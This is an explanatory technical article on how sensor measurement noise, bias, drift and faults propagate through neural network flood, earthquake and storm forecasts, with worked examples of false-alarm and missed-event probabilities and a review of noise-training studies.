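# Robustness of neural network hazard predictions to sensor measurement noise

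## How hazard warnings use sensors and neural networks

A hazard warning system uses measurements of rivers, rainfall, ground motion or the sea to make a forecast, then tells people to act before a flood, storm, earthquake or tsunami reaches them. Forecasters have traditionally used physical models, which are sets of equations for processes such as water storage or air motion. In recent years they have increasingly used neural networks, which are functions that engineers fit to past records. Google's neural network forecasts of river floods cover more than 2 billion people in 150 countries, according to Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*.

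These networks depend on sensor readings, and every reading contains some error. The harm to the warning depends on the kind and size of the error and on how strongly the network's output responds to it. Robustness is how little the predictions worsen when the inputs contain a specified kind and size of error.

### One flood warning, from gauge to phone

Shortly before midnight on 11 August 2021, Google's system forecast that the river at Hathidah, in Bihar, India, would reach the highest level in the gauge's records by 10 p.m. the next day. *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (Nevo, Morin and colleagues, 2021) describes the whole process that produced this forecast.

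Flood forecasts start with the height of the water, which hydrologists call the stage. India's Central Water Commission supplies hourly stage readings for Hathidah and for gauges upstream. Google adds NASA's satellite estimates of rainfall, which arrive about 12 hours late. Other systems use rain gauges on the ground. One forecast in Thessaly, central Greece, combines a single weather station at Pertouli with a single river gauge on the Pineios, so if either fails, it loses one of its two data sources. in.gr's *Με τεχνητή νοημοσύνη τα μοντέλα πρόβλεψης πλημμύρας στη Θεσσαλία* (2026) reports that the river there rose from about 20 cm to about 5 m between 1 and 2 April 2026, and that the system closely reproduced the rise while forecasting up to 12 hours ahead.

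Google's software then checks the data. In some countries a person reads the gauge and writes the number down, so the software looks for typical slips such as a misplaced decimal point. It also compares each reading with the previous one and with the gauge's history, and uses ad hoc rules to determine whether to keep a suspicious value. It fills short gaps with straight-line interpolation. For rainfall, it removes negative values and applies an upper limit of 200 mm an hour. Readings from a real flood also look suspicious, so a rule strict enough to reject every implausible jump might well have rejected the Pineios readings in April.

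The cleaned readings then go into the network. For Hathidah, these were hourly stage and rainfall from the past week and upstream stage from the past ten days. The network predicts the stage for each coming hour, up to 48 hours ahead. Each gauge has an alarm threshold, and the system issues a warning if the highest stage in the forecast exceeds it, so a single hour predicted too high is enough to raise an alarm.

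When the forecast passes the threshold, a second model maps the flood. Around Hathidah it predicted 533 square kilometres under water, compared with 163 when the river is low. Alerts then go to government agencies, to the Red Cross and, if the flood is severe enough, to phones inside the predicted flood area. The lead time, the time between the warning and the hazard's arrival, was about 22 hours. During the 2021 monsoon season, Google sent about 115 million such notifications to about 22 million people.

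Dublin City Council began a winter pilot in November 2026 with a neural network that predicts floods from river levels, rainfall and tides. In trials, it gave warnings 13 to 21 hours ahead, according to The Irish Times' *The most valuable thing we can give people is time* (2026). Council staff review every alert and make every decision about flood defences and public warnings.

### What the network computes

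A neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a fixed curve, and repeats this over several layers. The prediction is written f(x; θ), where x is the inputs and θ is all the weights. Training means running past inputs through the function, comparing each output with what the river did, and adjusting the weights to reduce the mismatch. Google's engineers trained their network on records from 2014 to 2020. They gave it no equation for flowing water, so the weights capture whatever relation held between the recorded readings and the later recorded stages, including any errors in those records.

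A river's response to rain depends on how wet the ground already is, and so on the weather of days or weeks before. That is the reason for using an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type of neural network for time series. An LSTM processes the readings one time step at a time and carries a list of numbers, the cell state, from each step to the next. Its central update is

c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

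Here c is the cell state and g is new information from the current reading. The factor f sets how much of the old state is kept, and i sets how much of the new information is added. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the network recomputes them at every step. When f stays close to 1, last week's rain can still affect today's forecast, and so can a wrong reading from last week.

Google's version uses two LSTMs, each with a cell state of 128 numbers. The first processes past readings up to the present. The second starts from the first one's final state and steps forward an hour at a time. The output at each step is a probability distribution over the river's water level, so the forecast includes an estimate of its uncertainty.

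Nevo and colleagues compared flood forecasts with a simple baseline that assumes the river level will not change. On their scale, 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means perfect. Across 167 gauges, the median score was 0.67 for the LSTM and 0.60 for a linear regression on the same kinds of input. An LSTM without any rainfall input still scored 0.66. So on these large, slow rivers, nearly all of the skill comes from the river gauge data, and errors in that data probably matter more than errors in the rainfall data. This would probably not hold for a small, steep catchment.

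Newer networks draw on more sources. The LSTM now behind Google's public flood site uses satellite rainfall, gauge-based rainfall and the output of two weather forecasting models, according to *The next chapter in flood resilience* (Nearing and Cohen, 2026). Its inputs therefore include forecast errors as well as instrument errors. *AIFL* (2026), which presents a river-flow LSTM from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, notes that developers usually train networks on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather, and then run them on live forecasts, which have different errors.

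### Earthquakes, tsunamis and storms

Earthquake warnings give only seconds of lead time. An earthquake sends out fast, weak P waves and slower, more damaging S waves. In ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates, the sensors closest to the epicentre detect the P waves, and data centres prepare a message about the stronger shaking to come (Congressional Research Service, *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System*). If the estimated earthquake meets the alert thresholds, the message prompts people to take cover and can trigger automatic protection of equipment (USGS, *earthquake early warning overview*). *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (Boone and Rodriguez, 2026) describes millions of people getting warnings by phone as earthquakes struck places including California, Venezuela and Japan.

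Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Universal neural networks for real-time earthquake early warning trained with generalized earthquakes*, fed seismometer recordings directly into neural networks, in 30-second windows that moved forward every half second. In a replay of the magnitude 6.1 Osaka earthquake of 2018, the networks placed the epicentre within 3.9 km four seconds after the first P wave arrived, but estimated the magnitude at 5.5. By the fifteenth second the estimate had reached 6.1. Waiting for more data improves the estimate, but a warning system has hardly any time to wait. Zhang and Zhang describe the same trade-off in conventional systems, where a rule that requires many stations to trigger delays the warning and a looser rule produces false alarms.

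Tsunamis leave only minutes for a warning if the earthquake is close to shore. Pressure sensors on the seafloor detect changes in the water above them, and Japan's S-net network has 150 stations with such sensors. In *Real-time probabilistic tsunami forecasting in Cascadia from sparse offshore pressure observations*, Henneking, Kutschera and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar network of 175 sensors off the Pacific Northwest. Their forecasts of wave height took less than a second to compute and were off by about 20 percent. They used data assimilation to combine the pressure readings with a physical model, and did not use a neural network.

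Data assimilation estimates the current state by combining many observations with an earlier forecast, weighting each more heavily the smaller its expected error. Storm forecasting relies on it to merge satellite and station data into a single estimate of the atmosphere, which a physical or neural weather model uses as its starting point. Suppose the earlier forecast was 20 °C with a typical error of 2 °C, and a station reports 23 °C with a typical error of 1 °C. The weight on the station is 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8, so the merged estimate is 22.4 °C. This works well if the stated errors are right. But if the true temperature was 20 °C and the station read high because its shelter was badly ventilated, the new forecast starts with an error of 2.4 °C.

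### How sensor readings go wrong

Measurement noise is random error that averages to zero over many readings. For example, strong wind makes the mechanism of a weighing rain gauge oscillate. *Measurement of Precipitation*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's instrument guide, advises averaging over one to five minutes to reduce the effect. Random error in river gauges is small. USGS's *How Streamflow is Measured* gives an accuracy of 0.01 foot (3 mm) or 0.2 percent of the stage (the height of the water), whichever is greater. At a stage of 5 m, that is about 1 cm.

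Bias pushes readings the same way each time, so averaging doesn't remove it. Wind carries raindrops past the opening of a gauge, so the gauge collects too little. WMO puts the typical loss at 2 to 10 percent for rain and 10 to 50 percent for snow. Mechanical and sampling errors in measurements of rainfall intensity are typically 5 to 15 percent, and larger in very heavy rain. Without correction, the common tipping-bucket gauge, which counts how often a small bucket fills and empties, reads too low in the intense rain that can cause floods.

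Laboratory accuracy figures can leave out errors that arise in the field. Good calibration reduces a thermometer's uncertainty to about 0.1 °C, but WMO notes that temperatures measured in an effective and an ineffective shelter may differ by 3 °C or more.

Drift is bias that changes slowly. The structure that holds a river gauge can settle into the bank, so USGS regularly surveys its gauges against fixed benchmarks nearby. At a workshop on water-level pressure sensors, USGS and other US government staff reported that some sensors were unreliable for long-term use because their electronics drifted. Drift has no typical size because it depends on the instrument and the time since its last check.

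A sensor fault is a failure that makes readings wrong or missing, such as a stuck value, a spike, or a lost signal. In May 2015, a flood on the Blanco River in Texas destroyed two of the gauges measuring it, although their builders had placed the shelters well above all previous flood peaks. USGS lost about 2 percent of readings across the gauges in its account of the floods, including readings from one of the worst-hit rivers.

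Many sensors can also share the same error. If ten rain gauges each have an independent random error of 10 percent, their average is off by only about 3 percent. If the same gale makes all ten read 10 percent low, the average is also 10 percent low, and comparing each gauge with its neighbours will not reveal the error.

### Why so little error is tolerable

Severe events are rare, so a network has few to train on. The Thessaly system had five years of data, and trikalaenimerosi.gr's *Πρόγνωση πλημμυρών με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* names two great storms in that period, Ianos and Daniel. Google had a median of four past floods per area for its flood maps. The Hathidah forecast was for a level at the top of the gauge's record, where a warning matters most and the network had the fewest examples.

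People can die when a warning system misses an event. Nevo and colleagues cite a count of more than 175,000 flood deaths worldwide over 27 years, and consider it too low. Warnings also fail when no neural network is involved. Storm Chandra flooded homes and roads in Dublin early in 2026, when one city park received two-thirds of its average January rain in a day. The Irish Times reports that there had been no rainfall warning for the city.

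False alarms do harm more slowly. A family that has twice moved its animals to high ground for nothing may stay put the third time. Established systems also produce false alarms. *The Government's Earthquake Warning System Has a 30% Accuracy Rate* (Phelan, 2026) describes ShakeAlert's alarms in December 2025 for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake that never happened. The problem is worse because hazards are rare, so nearly every forecast could raise a false alarm and very few could raise a correct one. Google's models ran every hour for 167 gauges over a five-month season, producing about 613,000 forecasts. If input errors pushed one in 10,000 of those over the warning threshold, there would be about 60 false alarms. Raising the threshold would remove some of them but cause more missed events.

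There are four main views about the greatest danger to these predictions. The first is that measurement noise is largely a matter of training, because a network trained on data with realistic errors can learn to tolerate them. The second is that average performance under random error gives too little assurance, so a warning system needs a proved limit on the harm from the worst possible input error of a given size. The third is that a network may respond too little to its inputs, so that it looks steady under noise but underpredicts extreme events. The fourth is that the main danger comes from the instruments, since biased, drifting and broken sensors may do far more damage than random noise.

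## How a measurement error becomes a wrong warning

A sensor error causes a wrong warning when it moves the forecast across the alarm threshold. How far the forecast moves depends on the size of the error and on the network's sensitivity, which is how much the output changes for a small change in one input. An error does little harm if either is small, as when the network hardly responds to a bad rain gauge, or responds strongly to a river gauge that is accurate to a centimetre.

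Consider an invented example. A network forecasts the river level at a town from one river gauge and the past day's rain. With perfect readings it would forecast 4.8 m, and the river will in fact reach 4.8 m. The alarm threshold is 5.0 m, so there should be no warning. The inputs have these invented properties:

| Input | Sensitivity | Typical error | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| River gauge | 0.9 m per m | 0.05 m | 0.045 m |
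| Rain | 0.02 m per mm | 10 mm | 0.20 m |

"Typical error" here means the standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of readings fall within one standard deviation of the true value. A 10 mm error in measuring a 100 mm storm is 10 percent, which is ordinary for a rain gauge.

### Adding up the input errors

For small enough errors, a smooth function is almost a straight line. If the readings x contain errors e₁ and e₂, then

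f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂

where g₁ and g₂ are the two sensitivities. The full list of sensitivities is the gradient, g. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute it with backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses. Anyone who doesn't can raise one input slightly, run the network again and see how far the output moves.

Measurement noise averages to zero, so in this approximation it leaves the average forecast at 4.8 m and only scatters individual forecasts around it. The width of the scatter comes from squaring the effects and adding them:

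variance = (0.9 × 0.05)² + (0.02 × 10)² = 0.002 + 0.040 = 0.042 m²

The square root is 0.205 m, which is less than the 0.245 m from adding the two effects, because independent errors often point in opposite directions.

With many inputs, the same rule becomes g′Sg, where S is the covariance matrix of the input errors. The diagonal of S holds the variance of each input's error, and the other entries measure how pairs of errors vary together. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (Adams and Venturi, 2026) applies this rule to neural networks and adds a term of the same form for uncertainty in the weights.

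Squaring the effects makes the largest one dominate. Rain accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the example, so a perfect river gauge would reduce the output error only from 0.205 m to 0.200 m.

### Crossing the threshold

A false alarm requires an error of at least +0.2 m, which is 0.98 standard deviations. If the output error is normally distributed, the chance of that is about 16 percent. In general, the chance is 1 − Φ((T − m)/s), where T is the threshold, m is the average forecast, s is its standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. This is the chance for a single forecast, and the number of false alarms in a year also depends on how often the river comes this close to the threshold.

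The same instruments and network can cause a missed event as well as a false alarm. If the river will reach 5.2 m and the network would forecast that level from perfect readings, an error of −0.2 m or worse cancels the warning. The chance of such an error is again 16 percent.

The error rarely changes the decision when the forecast is far from the threshold. If the error-free forecast is 4.0 m, the chance of a false alarm is about one in two million. The table shows the chance of a wrong decision at several levels for three sets of rain gauges.

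| Error-free forecast | Wrong decision | One rain gauge | Four independent gauges | Four gauges, all biased by +10 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | False alarm | 0.7% | below 0.001% | 0.3% |
| 4.8 m | False alarm | 16% | 3% | 50% |
| 4.9 m | False alarm | 31% | 18% | 82% |
| 5.1 m | Missed event | 31% | 18% | 0.3% |
| 5.2 m | Missed event | 16% | 3% | 0.01% |
| 5.5 m | Missed event | 0.7% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

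Averaging four independent gauges halves the rain error, from 10 mm to 5 mm, because the error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readings. The output error falls to 0.11 m, and the chance of a false alarm at 4.8 m falls to 3 percent. With sixteen gauges, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 0.15 percent. At that point the river gauge would account for almost half of the remaining variance, and adding more rain gauges would soon stop being worthwhile.

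All of this assumes that the gauges' errors are independent. If every gauge also has the same bias of +10 mm, the forecast centres on 5.0 m instead of 4.8 m, and half of all forecasts cross the threshold however many gauges there are. If the forecast would centre on 4.9 m without the bias, adding gauges increases the chance of a false alarm, from 69 percent with one gauge to 82 percent with four, because there is less random scatter to bring the forecast back below the threshold.

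The lower half of the table shows that the same bias nearly eliminates missed events. A negative bias would instead increase missed events and reduce false alarms. Negative bias is more realistic because wind makes rain gauges read low. A bias of −10 mm shared by all the gauges would give a 50 percent chance of missing the 5.2 m flood.

Many real errors are partly shared between gauges. If n gauges each have error variance s² and any two of them have error correlation r, their average has error variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With r = 0.5, four gauges reduce the chance of a false alarm at 4.8 m only to 11 percent, and adding more gauges cannot bring it below about 9 percent. A network designer who assumes the errors are independent would expect 3 percent with four gauges.

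The forecaster on duty has a harder question to answer because the error-free forecast is unknown. When the screen shows 4.8 m, the forecaster wants to know how likely it is that correct readings would have produced a forecast above 5.0 m. If every river level were equally common, this probability would also be 16 percent. It is usually smaller because high levels are rarer than low ones, and calculating it requires the record of past levels as well as the sensor errors.

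A forecast also covers many hours, and any one of them can set off the alarm. If the error-free forecast is 4.8 m for each of four hours near the peak, the chance that at least one crosses the alarm threshold is 16 percent if they share a single error and 51 percent if their errors are independent. Hours forecast from the same readings share most of their error, so the real chance should be closer to 16 percent.

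### When random noise shifts the average

Errors in rain readings can raise the average forecast even when the readings have no bias, because rivers often respond more steeply as rainfall increases. Once the ground is soaked, more of each extra millimetre runs off, so reading the rain 10 mm too high raises the forecast by more than reading it 10 mm too low reduces it. The straight-line approximation leaves out this effect because it makes positive and negative errors cancel exactly.

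This shift is approximately half the trace of HS. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how fast each sensitivity changes as the inputs change. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the errors are independent, calculating the shift means multiplying each input's own second derivative by its error variance, adding the results and halving the total.

Suppose the invented network's sensitivity to rain increases by 0.001 m per mm for every extra millimetre. Measurement noise then raises the average forecast by ½ × 0.001 × 10² = 0.05 m, to 4.85 m. Averaging four independent gauges would reduce this shift to about 0.01 m, because the shift is proportional to the noise variance, which averaging divides by four.

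Metrologists have had trouble with this effect too. The main text of the international guide to measurement uncertainty, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), corrects the variance for curvature but doesn't mention that the estimate itself needs correcting. JCGM's draft amendment, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), adds the missing term. Its final circulation began in December 2025, according to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026).

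A zero gradient is poor evidence that an input doesn't matter. In their slides *Amending an inconsistency in JCGM 100:2008 (GUM 1995 with minor corrections)*, Bich and Pennecchi (2025) give a simple example of how badly the first-order formula can fail. They add the squares of two quantities, each with a typical error of 0.005. When both quantities are zero, both sensitivities are zero, so the formula gives an output error of exactly zero. The output's correct average is 0.00005, with a standard deviation of the same size. When one of the quantities is 0.05, ten times its error, the first-order standard deviation is within half a percent of the correct one.

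Curvature also widens the scatter. *On Higher Order Corrections for Propagating Uncertainties* (Wang and Iyer, 2005) derives second-order formulas for the uncertainty and supplies a program to calculate them. In the invented example, the standard deviation increases from 0.205 m to 0.217 m. A normal distribution with the corrected average and standard deviation gives a 24 percent chance of a false alarm, while integrating over both errors gives the exact chance, 21 percent.

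So the first-order answer of 16 percent was too low, and the corrected one is too high. Both are wrong because curvature makes the distribution lopsided, with a long tail of high forecasts, and an average and a standard deviation cannot describe that shape. Bich (2025), in *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)*, writes that the average of a lopsided distribution may be far from the most probable value, and that the most probable value might be closer to the truth.

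### Where the formulas break down

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The graph of a ReLU unit is two straight lines that meet at a kink, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Software that evaluates ½ trace(HS) for a ReLU network will therefore return a shift of zero, which can be wrong. If a single unit's input sits exactly at the kink and has random error of standard deviation σ, negative errors give zero and positive errors pass through, so the average output is about 0.4σ.

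*Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) derives exact formulas for the mean and variance of a network's output when the input errors are normally distributed. The formulas apply to networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. With more layers, the inputs to the later units are no longer normally distributed, so the exact method doesn't work.

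Kinks may affect the straight-line formula less than this suggests. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, studied leaky ReLU units, which have a small slope below zero instead of none. The formula is exact for such a network until a measurement error pushes some unit across its kink. They trained networks with up to 20 layers, added noise of various sizes to the 31 inputs, and compared the formula with 100,000 simulated cases. Even for large noise, the formula gave accurate means and variances, apparently because the approximation errors at different units tend to cancel.

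The formula predicted the shape of the distribution less accurately. At the larger noise levels, some outputs lost their symmetric bell shape and had heavier tails than predicted. This error matters for a warning system because, when the forecast is well below the threshold, only the tail of the distribution reaches it.

An LSTM has no kinks of this kind, but its units' response curves flatten out, or saturate, at large positive or negative inputs. The commonly used tanh curve, for example, has a slope of only 0.01 at an input of 3. For an error of −2, the first-order formula gives a change of −0.02, but the actual change is −0.23 because the error moves the input to 1, where the curve is much steeper.

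The data checks that run before the network can also affect the warning, because a small change in one reading can determine whether the software keeps or discards it. The network's gradient contains no information about these checks.

Large errors can make the calculated chance of a false alarm wrong even if the network is perfectly linear. If, in the invented example, 95 percent of rain readings have the usual error standard deviation of 10 mm and the other 5 percent have one of 50 mm, the formula correctly gives an output error standard deviation of 0.30 m. At an error-free forecast of 4.0 m, a normal distribution with that standard deviation gives a 0.04 percent chance of a false alarm. The true chance is 0.8 percent, about twenty times higher, and almost all of it comes from the few bad readings. The reliability of forecasts far from the threshold therefore depends on how often very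 large errors occur, which the standard deviation alone cannot show.

The remedy in all these cases is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random set of input errors, adds them to the readings, runs every step from data cleaning to alarm, and repeats this many times. The fraction of runs that cross the threshold estimates the chance of a wrong warning. Bich calls this method authoritative where there is no prior knowledge of the quantity being measured. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use it to test networks as black boxes, without looking at their weights.

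Simulation needs many runs to be precise. Thompson and McCrory compared simulated means with their exact ones for a small network that estimates battery health, and found that the difference shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs. Going from a thousand runs to a million made it about 32 times smaller. For the 16 percent chance in the invented example, a thousand runs give an uncertainty of about one percentage point, which is precise enough. For the one-in-two-million chance at 4.0 m, seeing a hundred false alarms would take almost 200 million runs.

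A simulation's results also depend on what its designer assumes about the errors. If four rain gauges share a bias of +10 mm but the designer draws their errors independently, a million runs will converge on 3 percent when the correct answer is 50 percent. Random draws rarely include the worst combination of errors, so some researchers prefer a certified bound.

### Forecasts that build on earlier forecasts

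Many models predict one step ahead and then use that prediction as the input for the next step, so an error in the first step becomes an input error in the second. *Performance Bounds for Neural Network Estimators* (Hashemi, Fazlyab and Ruths, 2021) avoids this with a network that predicts the next sensor reading only from actual readings, which keeps the range of input error the same at every step. The system raises an alarm when a new reading falls outside the range that ordinary noise could explain.

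This lets them prove a limit on the false-alarm rate. If each reading's noise stays within a chosen range with probability p, and the network uses the current reading and N earlier ones, the rate is at most 1 − p^(N+2). With p = 0.99 and five readings, the limit is 6 percent. With a week of hourly readings, it is 82 percent, which is too high to be useful, and p would have to be 0.9999 to bring it below 2 percent. The proof assumes that the noise is independent and that the network's own prediction error is negligible.

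A flood forecast two days ahead cannot use readings from tomorrow. Let a be the sensitivity of the next predicted level to the current one, and let q be the variance that new inputs add at each step. The error variance v then follows

v(t+1) = a² · v(t) + q

If a is below 1, old errors fade and the total levels off. If a is above 1, they grow at every step.

Suppose the invented network uses its own forecast as the river level for the next step, together with a new rainfall figure that has an independent 10 mm error, and that the error-free forecast stays at 4.8 m. Since a is 0.9, the output error grows from 0.205 m after one step to 0.39 m after six, and eventually levels off at 0.46 m. By the sixth step, the chance of a false crossing is 30 percent. If a were 1.1, the error would reach 0.64 m after six steps and keep growing.

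A bias grows much faster than random error. If every rainfall figure is 10 mm too high, the forecast is 0.2 m too high after one step, 0.94 m after six, and eventually 2.0 m. The errors from a bias all have the same sign, so they add up across steps instead of partly cancelling as random errors do. The forecast can therefore end up far from the true value even if the effect of each old error gradually fades.

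An LSTM's cell state also carries errors forward. On the direct path, each step multiplies an old error by the forget gate's value, f. After a week of hourly steps, 18 percent of an error remains if f stays at 0.99, and almost none if it stays at 0.9. The error can still grow by other routes, because the network's earlier output also affects f and the other gates.

With several variables the rule becomes S(t+1) = J S(t) J′, where J is the matrix of sensitivities of every output to every input. Adams and Venturi tested it on a network that imitates the Lorenz-63 equations, a three-variable model of convection. The system is chaotic, and a small error grows about a hundredfold over 511 steps, or just under 1 percent per step. They compared the formula's predicted spread with the spread of 3,000 simulated forecasts. The formula overestimated the spread from the start and became unstable after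 about 200 steps. Real trajectories in this system stay within a limited region, which limits their spread, and a linear formula can't represent that limit.

To solve this, they followed a set of separate forecasts, applied the formula around each one for 20 steps, and then drew new starting points from the results. With 1,000 forecasts, this closely matched the full simulation, and 100 worked about as well.

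Adams and Venturi also allowed for errors in the network's weights. These errors behave much like a bias, since the network applies the same slightly wrong weights at every step. After the first step, the forecast error is correlated with the weight errors, and a calculation has to include this correlation. In a larger test with 200 variables, leaving it out made the predicted spread much too small.

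A forecasting system that restarts every hour from the latest gauge level discards the errors that built up in its previous forecast, so errors can accumulate only over the lead time of one forecast. If the gauge is biased, however, each new forecast starts with the same error.

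## The view that networks can learn to absorb sensor noise

Random errors in separate sensors partly cancel, so a network with many inputs has some protection against measurement noise. Training can add more by giving less weight to unreliable sensors. Nobody has to identify those sensors in advance, provided that the training records contain the same kinds of error that will occur in service.

Suppose two rain gauges measure the same storm with independent errors, typically 5 mm for one and 10 mm for the other. A plain average has a typical error of 5.6 mm, which is worse than the good gauge alone. The best combination weights each gauge by the inverse of its error variance, which gives 0.8 to the good gauge and 0.2 to the bad one and reduces the typical error to 4.5 mm. Data assimilation uses the same rule, but someone has to supply the error sizes. A network trained to minimise squared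 error on noisy records learns weights close to these without being given the error sizes, because any other weights would make its errors larger.

A network can't learn from clean training data how much weight to give each gauge. If both gauges read perfectly during training, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 fit the records exactly, but so do weights of 0 and 1, or 5 and −4. With 5 on the good gauge and −4 on the bad one, the gauges' ordinary errors would combine into an error of 47 mm. A network could therefore score perfectly in a clean test and still be useless once installed.

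### Noise training as a penalty on sensitivity

Noise training adds new random errors to the inputs each time an example is used in training. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) derived its effect on a network that minimises squared error.

Let y(x) be the network's prediction, t the true value and ξ the added noise. Each ξᵢ averages to zero, has variance η² and is independent of the others. For small noise,

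y(x + ξ) ≈ y + Σ ξᵢyᵢ + ½ ΣΣ ξᵢξⱼyᵢⱼ

where yᵢ is the sensitivity to input i and yᵢⱼ are the second derivatives. Now subtract t, square the result and average over the noise. Every term with a single ξ averages to zero. A product ξᵢξⱼ also averages to zero unless i and j are the same input, in which case it averages to η². To order η², this leaves

average of (y(x + ξ) − t)² ≈ (y − t)² + η² Σ yᵢ² + η² Σ (y − t)yᵢᵢ

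(Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on the last term. The result is the same either way.)

The last term looks awkward because it can be negative, but it drops out. Squared error is smallest when y(x) equals the average of t over all cases with the same inputs, which statisticians call the conditional average. With a little noise, the best prediction differs from that average only by an amount proportional to η². The average of y − t is therefore of order η², and multiplying it by the η² in front gives something of order η⁴, which is negligible. So noise training amounts to minimising

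squared error + η² Σ yᵢ²

The second part is a penalty on the squared gradient. If the inputs have different noise variances, each squared sensitivity is multiplied by its own variance, and the penalty becomes the first-order output variance, g′Sg, that gave the scatter of forecasts in the invented flood example. Noise training therefore reduces that scatter directly but loses some accuracy on clean data. For rain in that example, the penalty is 0.04 m², and halving the sensitivity would reduce it to 0.01 m². Training would make that change if the change added less than 0.03 m² to the rest of the squared error.

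Engineers can also add the penalty directly to the training objective instead of training with noise. Bishop showed that the two methods are equivalent for small noise. He derived a similar penalty for networks that output a probability p, such as the chance of a flood. This penalty can be written as the squared gradient of the log-odds times p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so training with noise flattens the log-odds most where flood and no flood look equally likely.

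The derivation assumes small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to represent the conditional average. A rainfall error of 30 percent isn't small, so experiments are needed to show whether training with noise works at realistic error levels.

### Rainfall errors in 516 American river basins

The most direct test for rivers is a University of Manitoba master's thesis, *Exploring the Applicability and Reliability of Machine Learning tools in Streamflow Forecasting* (Lewkebandara, 2025). Lewkebandara trained LSTMs to predict the next day's flow in 516 US basins from the previous 365 days of data, and added noise to the last three days of rainfall. The noise raised or lowered each day's rainfall by a random percentage, drawn uniformly from zero up to a limit of 10, 30 or 50 percent. At the 50 percent limit, the standard deviation of the error is 29 percent, well above the 5 to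 15 percent typical of rain gauges. Some networks received noisy rainfall only in testing, and others received it in both training and testing.

The main score was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than predicting the river's average flow every day. That baseline is easier to beat than the one used in Google's flood scores, which is predicting that the river level won't change.

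Networks trained with noise scored above 0.7 in more than 55 percent of the basins, even at the 50 percent limit. Networks trained without noise but tested with it did significantly worse in most basins, especially in the eastern half of the country. This comparison is the best evidence for noise training in river forecasting, because the two groups were tested with the same rainfall errors and differed only in their training data.

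The predictions were worse for peak flows. Even with noise training, the average percentage error in peak flow was 0 to 150 percent higher in most basins than with clean rain, so a 20 percent error could become 50 percent. For flow over the whole record, the increase was mostly between 0 and 100 percent. Lewkebandara concludes that LSTMs with noisy inputs follow a river's general course better than its peaks, which is tolerable for planning water supplies but a limitation for flood forecasting.

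The test was also fairly mild. The networks received clean past streamflow data along with the noisy rainfall, and multiplying rainfall by a random factor never turns a dry day into a wet one or removes a storm completely. Lewkebandara notes that real rainfall errors are often biased or shared between places, and that errors lasting longer than three days might compound. Lewkebandara also suggests that LSTMs could outperform traditional models where rainfall data are poor, but the noise experiments included no physical model, so checking this would require a side-by-side test like the German river comparison discussed later.

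In 73 percent of the basins, the noise raised the percentage error by less than 25 points at the 50 percent limit. The more sensitive basins tended to be dry, with little forest and more frequent extremes of rainfall. Lewkebandara attributes the difference to leaves, which intercept some of the rain, and to steady, humid climates, which give the network a stable pattern to rely on. Dry basins with sudden heavy rain are also prone to flash floods, so noise training may help least where warnings have the shortest lead time.

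### Noisy gauges and a flood map

Tong, Si and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of noise on a different task in *C-STRIDE*. Their network predicts water depth one hour ahead across the Des Plaines River basin near Chicago, in 30 m cells. Its inputs are the last 12 hours of water levels from only six river gauges, a grid of 507 rainfall values for each hour and a terrain map. They trained it on 90 simulated storms and tested it on four others.

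Simulated gauges have no measurement noise, so Tong and colleagues added noise to the gauge levels and the rainfall in both training and testing. At a noise level of 0.20, the standard deviation of the gauge noise at each hour was one-fifth of the spread among the six gauges. They scaled the rainfall noise the same way, using the spread among the 507 rainfall values.

| Noise level | Relative depth error | Root-mean-square error |
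|---|---|---|
| None | 10.63% | 6.3 cm |
| 0.05 | 11.77% | 7.0 cm |
| 0.10 | 12.17% | 7.3 cm |
| 0.20 | 12.43% | 7.4 cm |

Most of the added error appears at the lowest noise level. If the network's sensitivities had stayed the same, quadrupling the noise from 0.05 to 0.20 would have multiplied the added squared error by 16, but it rose by a factor of only about 1.6. This would be expected if training makes the network less sensitive to an input as that input gets noisier, so that it relies more on noise-free inputs such as terrain. Scores in the Manitoba thesis similarly hardly differed between the 10 and 50 percent limits. Chance may explain part of the pattern, since each noise level had its own separately trained network. Tong and colleagues also didn't report how a network trained on clean gauges performs with noisy ones, so their figures don't show how much noise training helped keep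 the added error small.

Another of their experiments shows that averaging can cancel much of the noise, even in a network trained without it. They used that network to forecast 24 hours ahead and added random errors to the future rainfall. The errors averaged 0.28 mm an hour in size, against an average rainfall of 0.81 mm an hour. The depth error at 24 hours rose only from 14.48 to 14.72 percent. Each of the 507 rainfall values had an independent error, and the average of 507 independent errors is about 22 times smaller than a single one. A real rainfall forecast often puts the whole storm in the wrong place, which makes hundreds of neighbouring values wrong together. Tong and colleagues list storm displacement among the errors they have yet to test.

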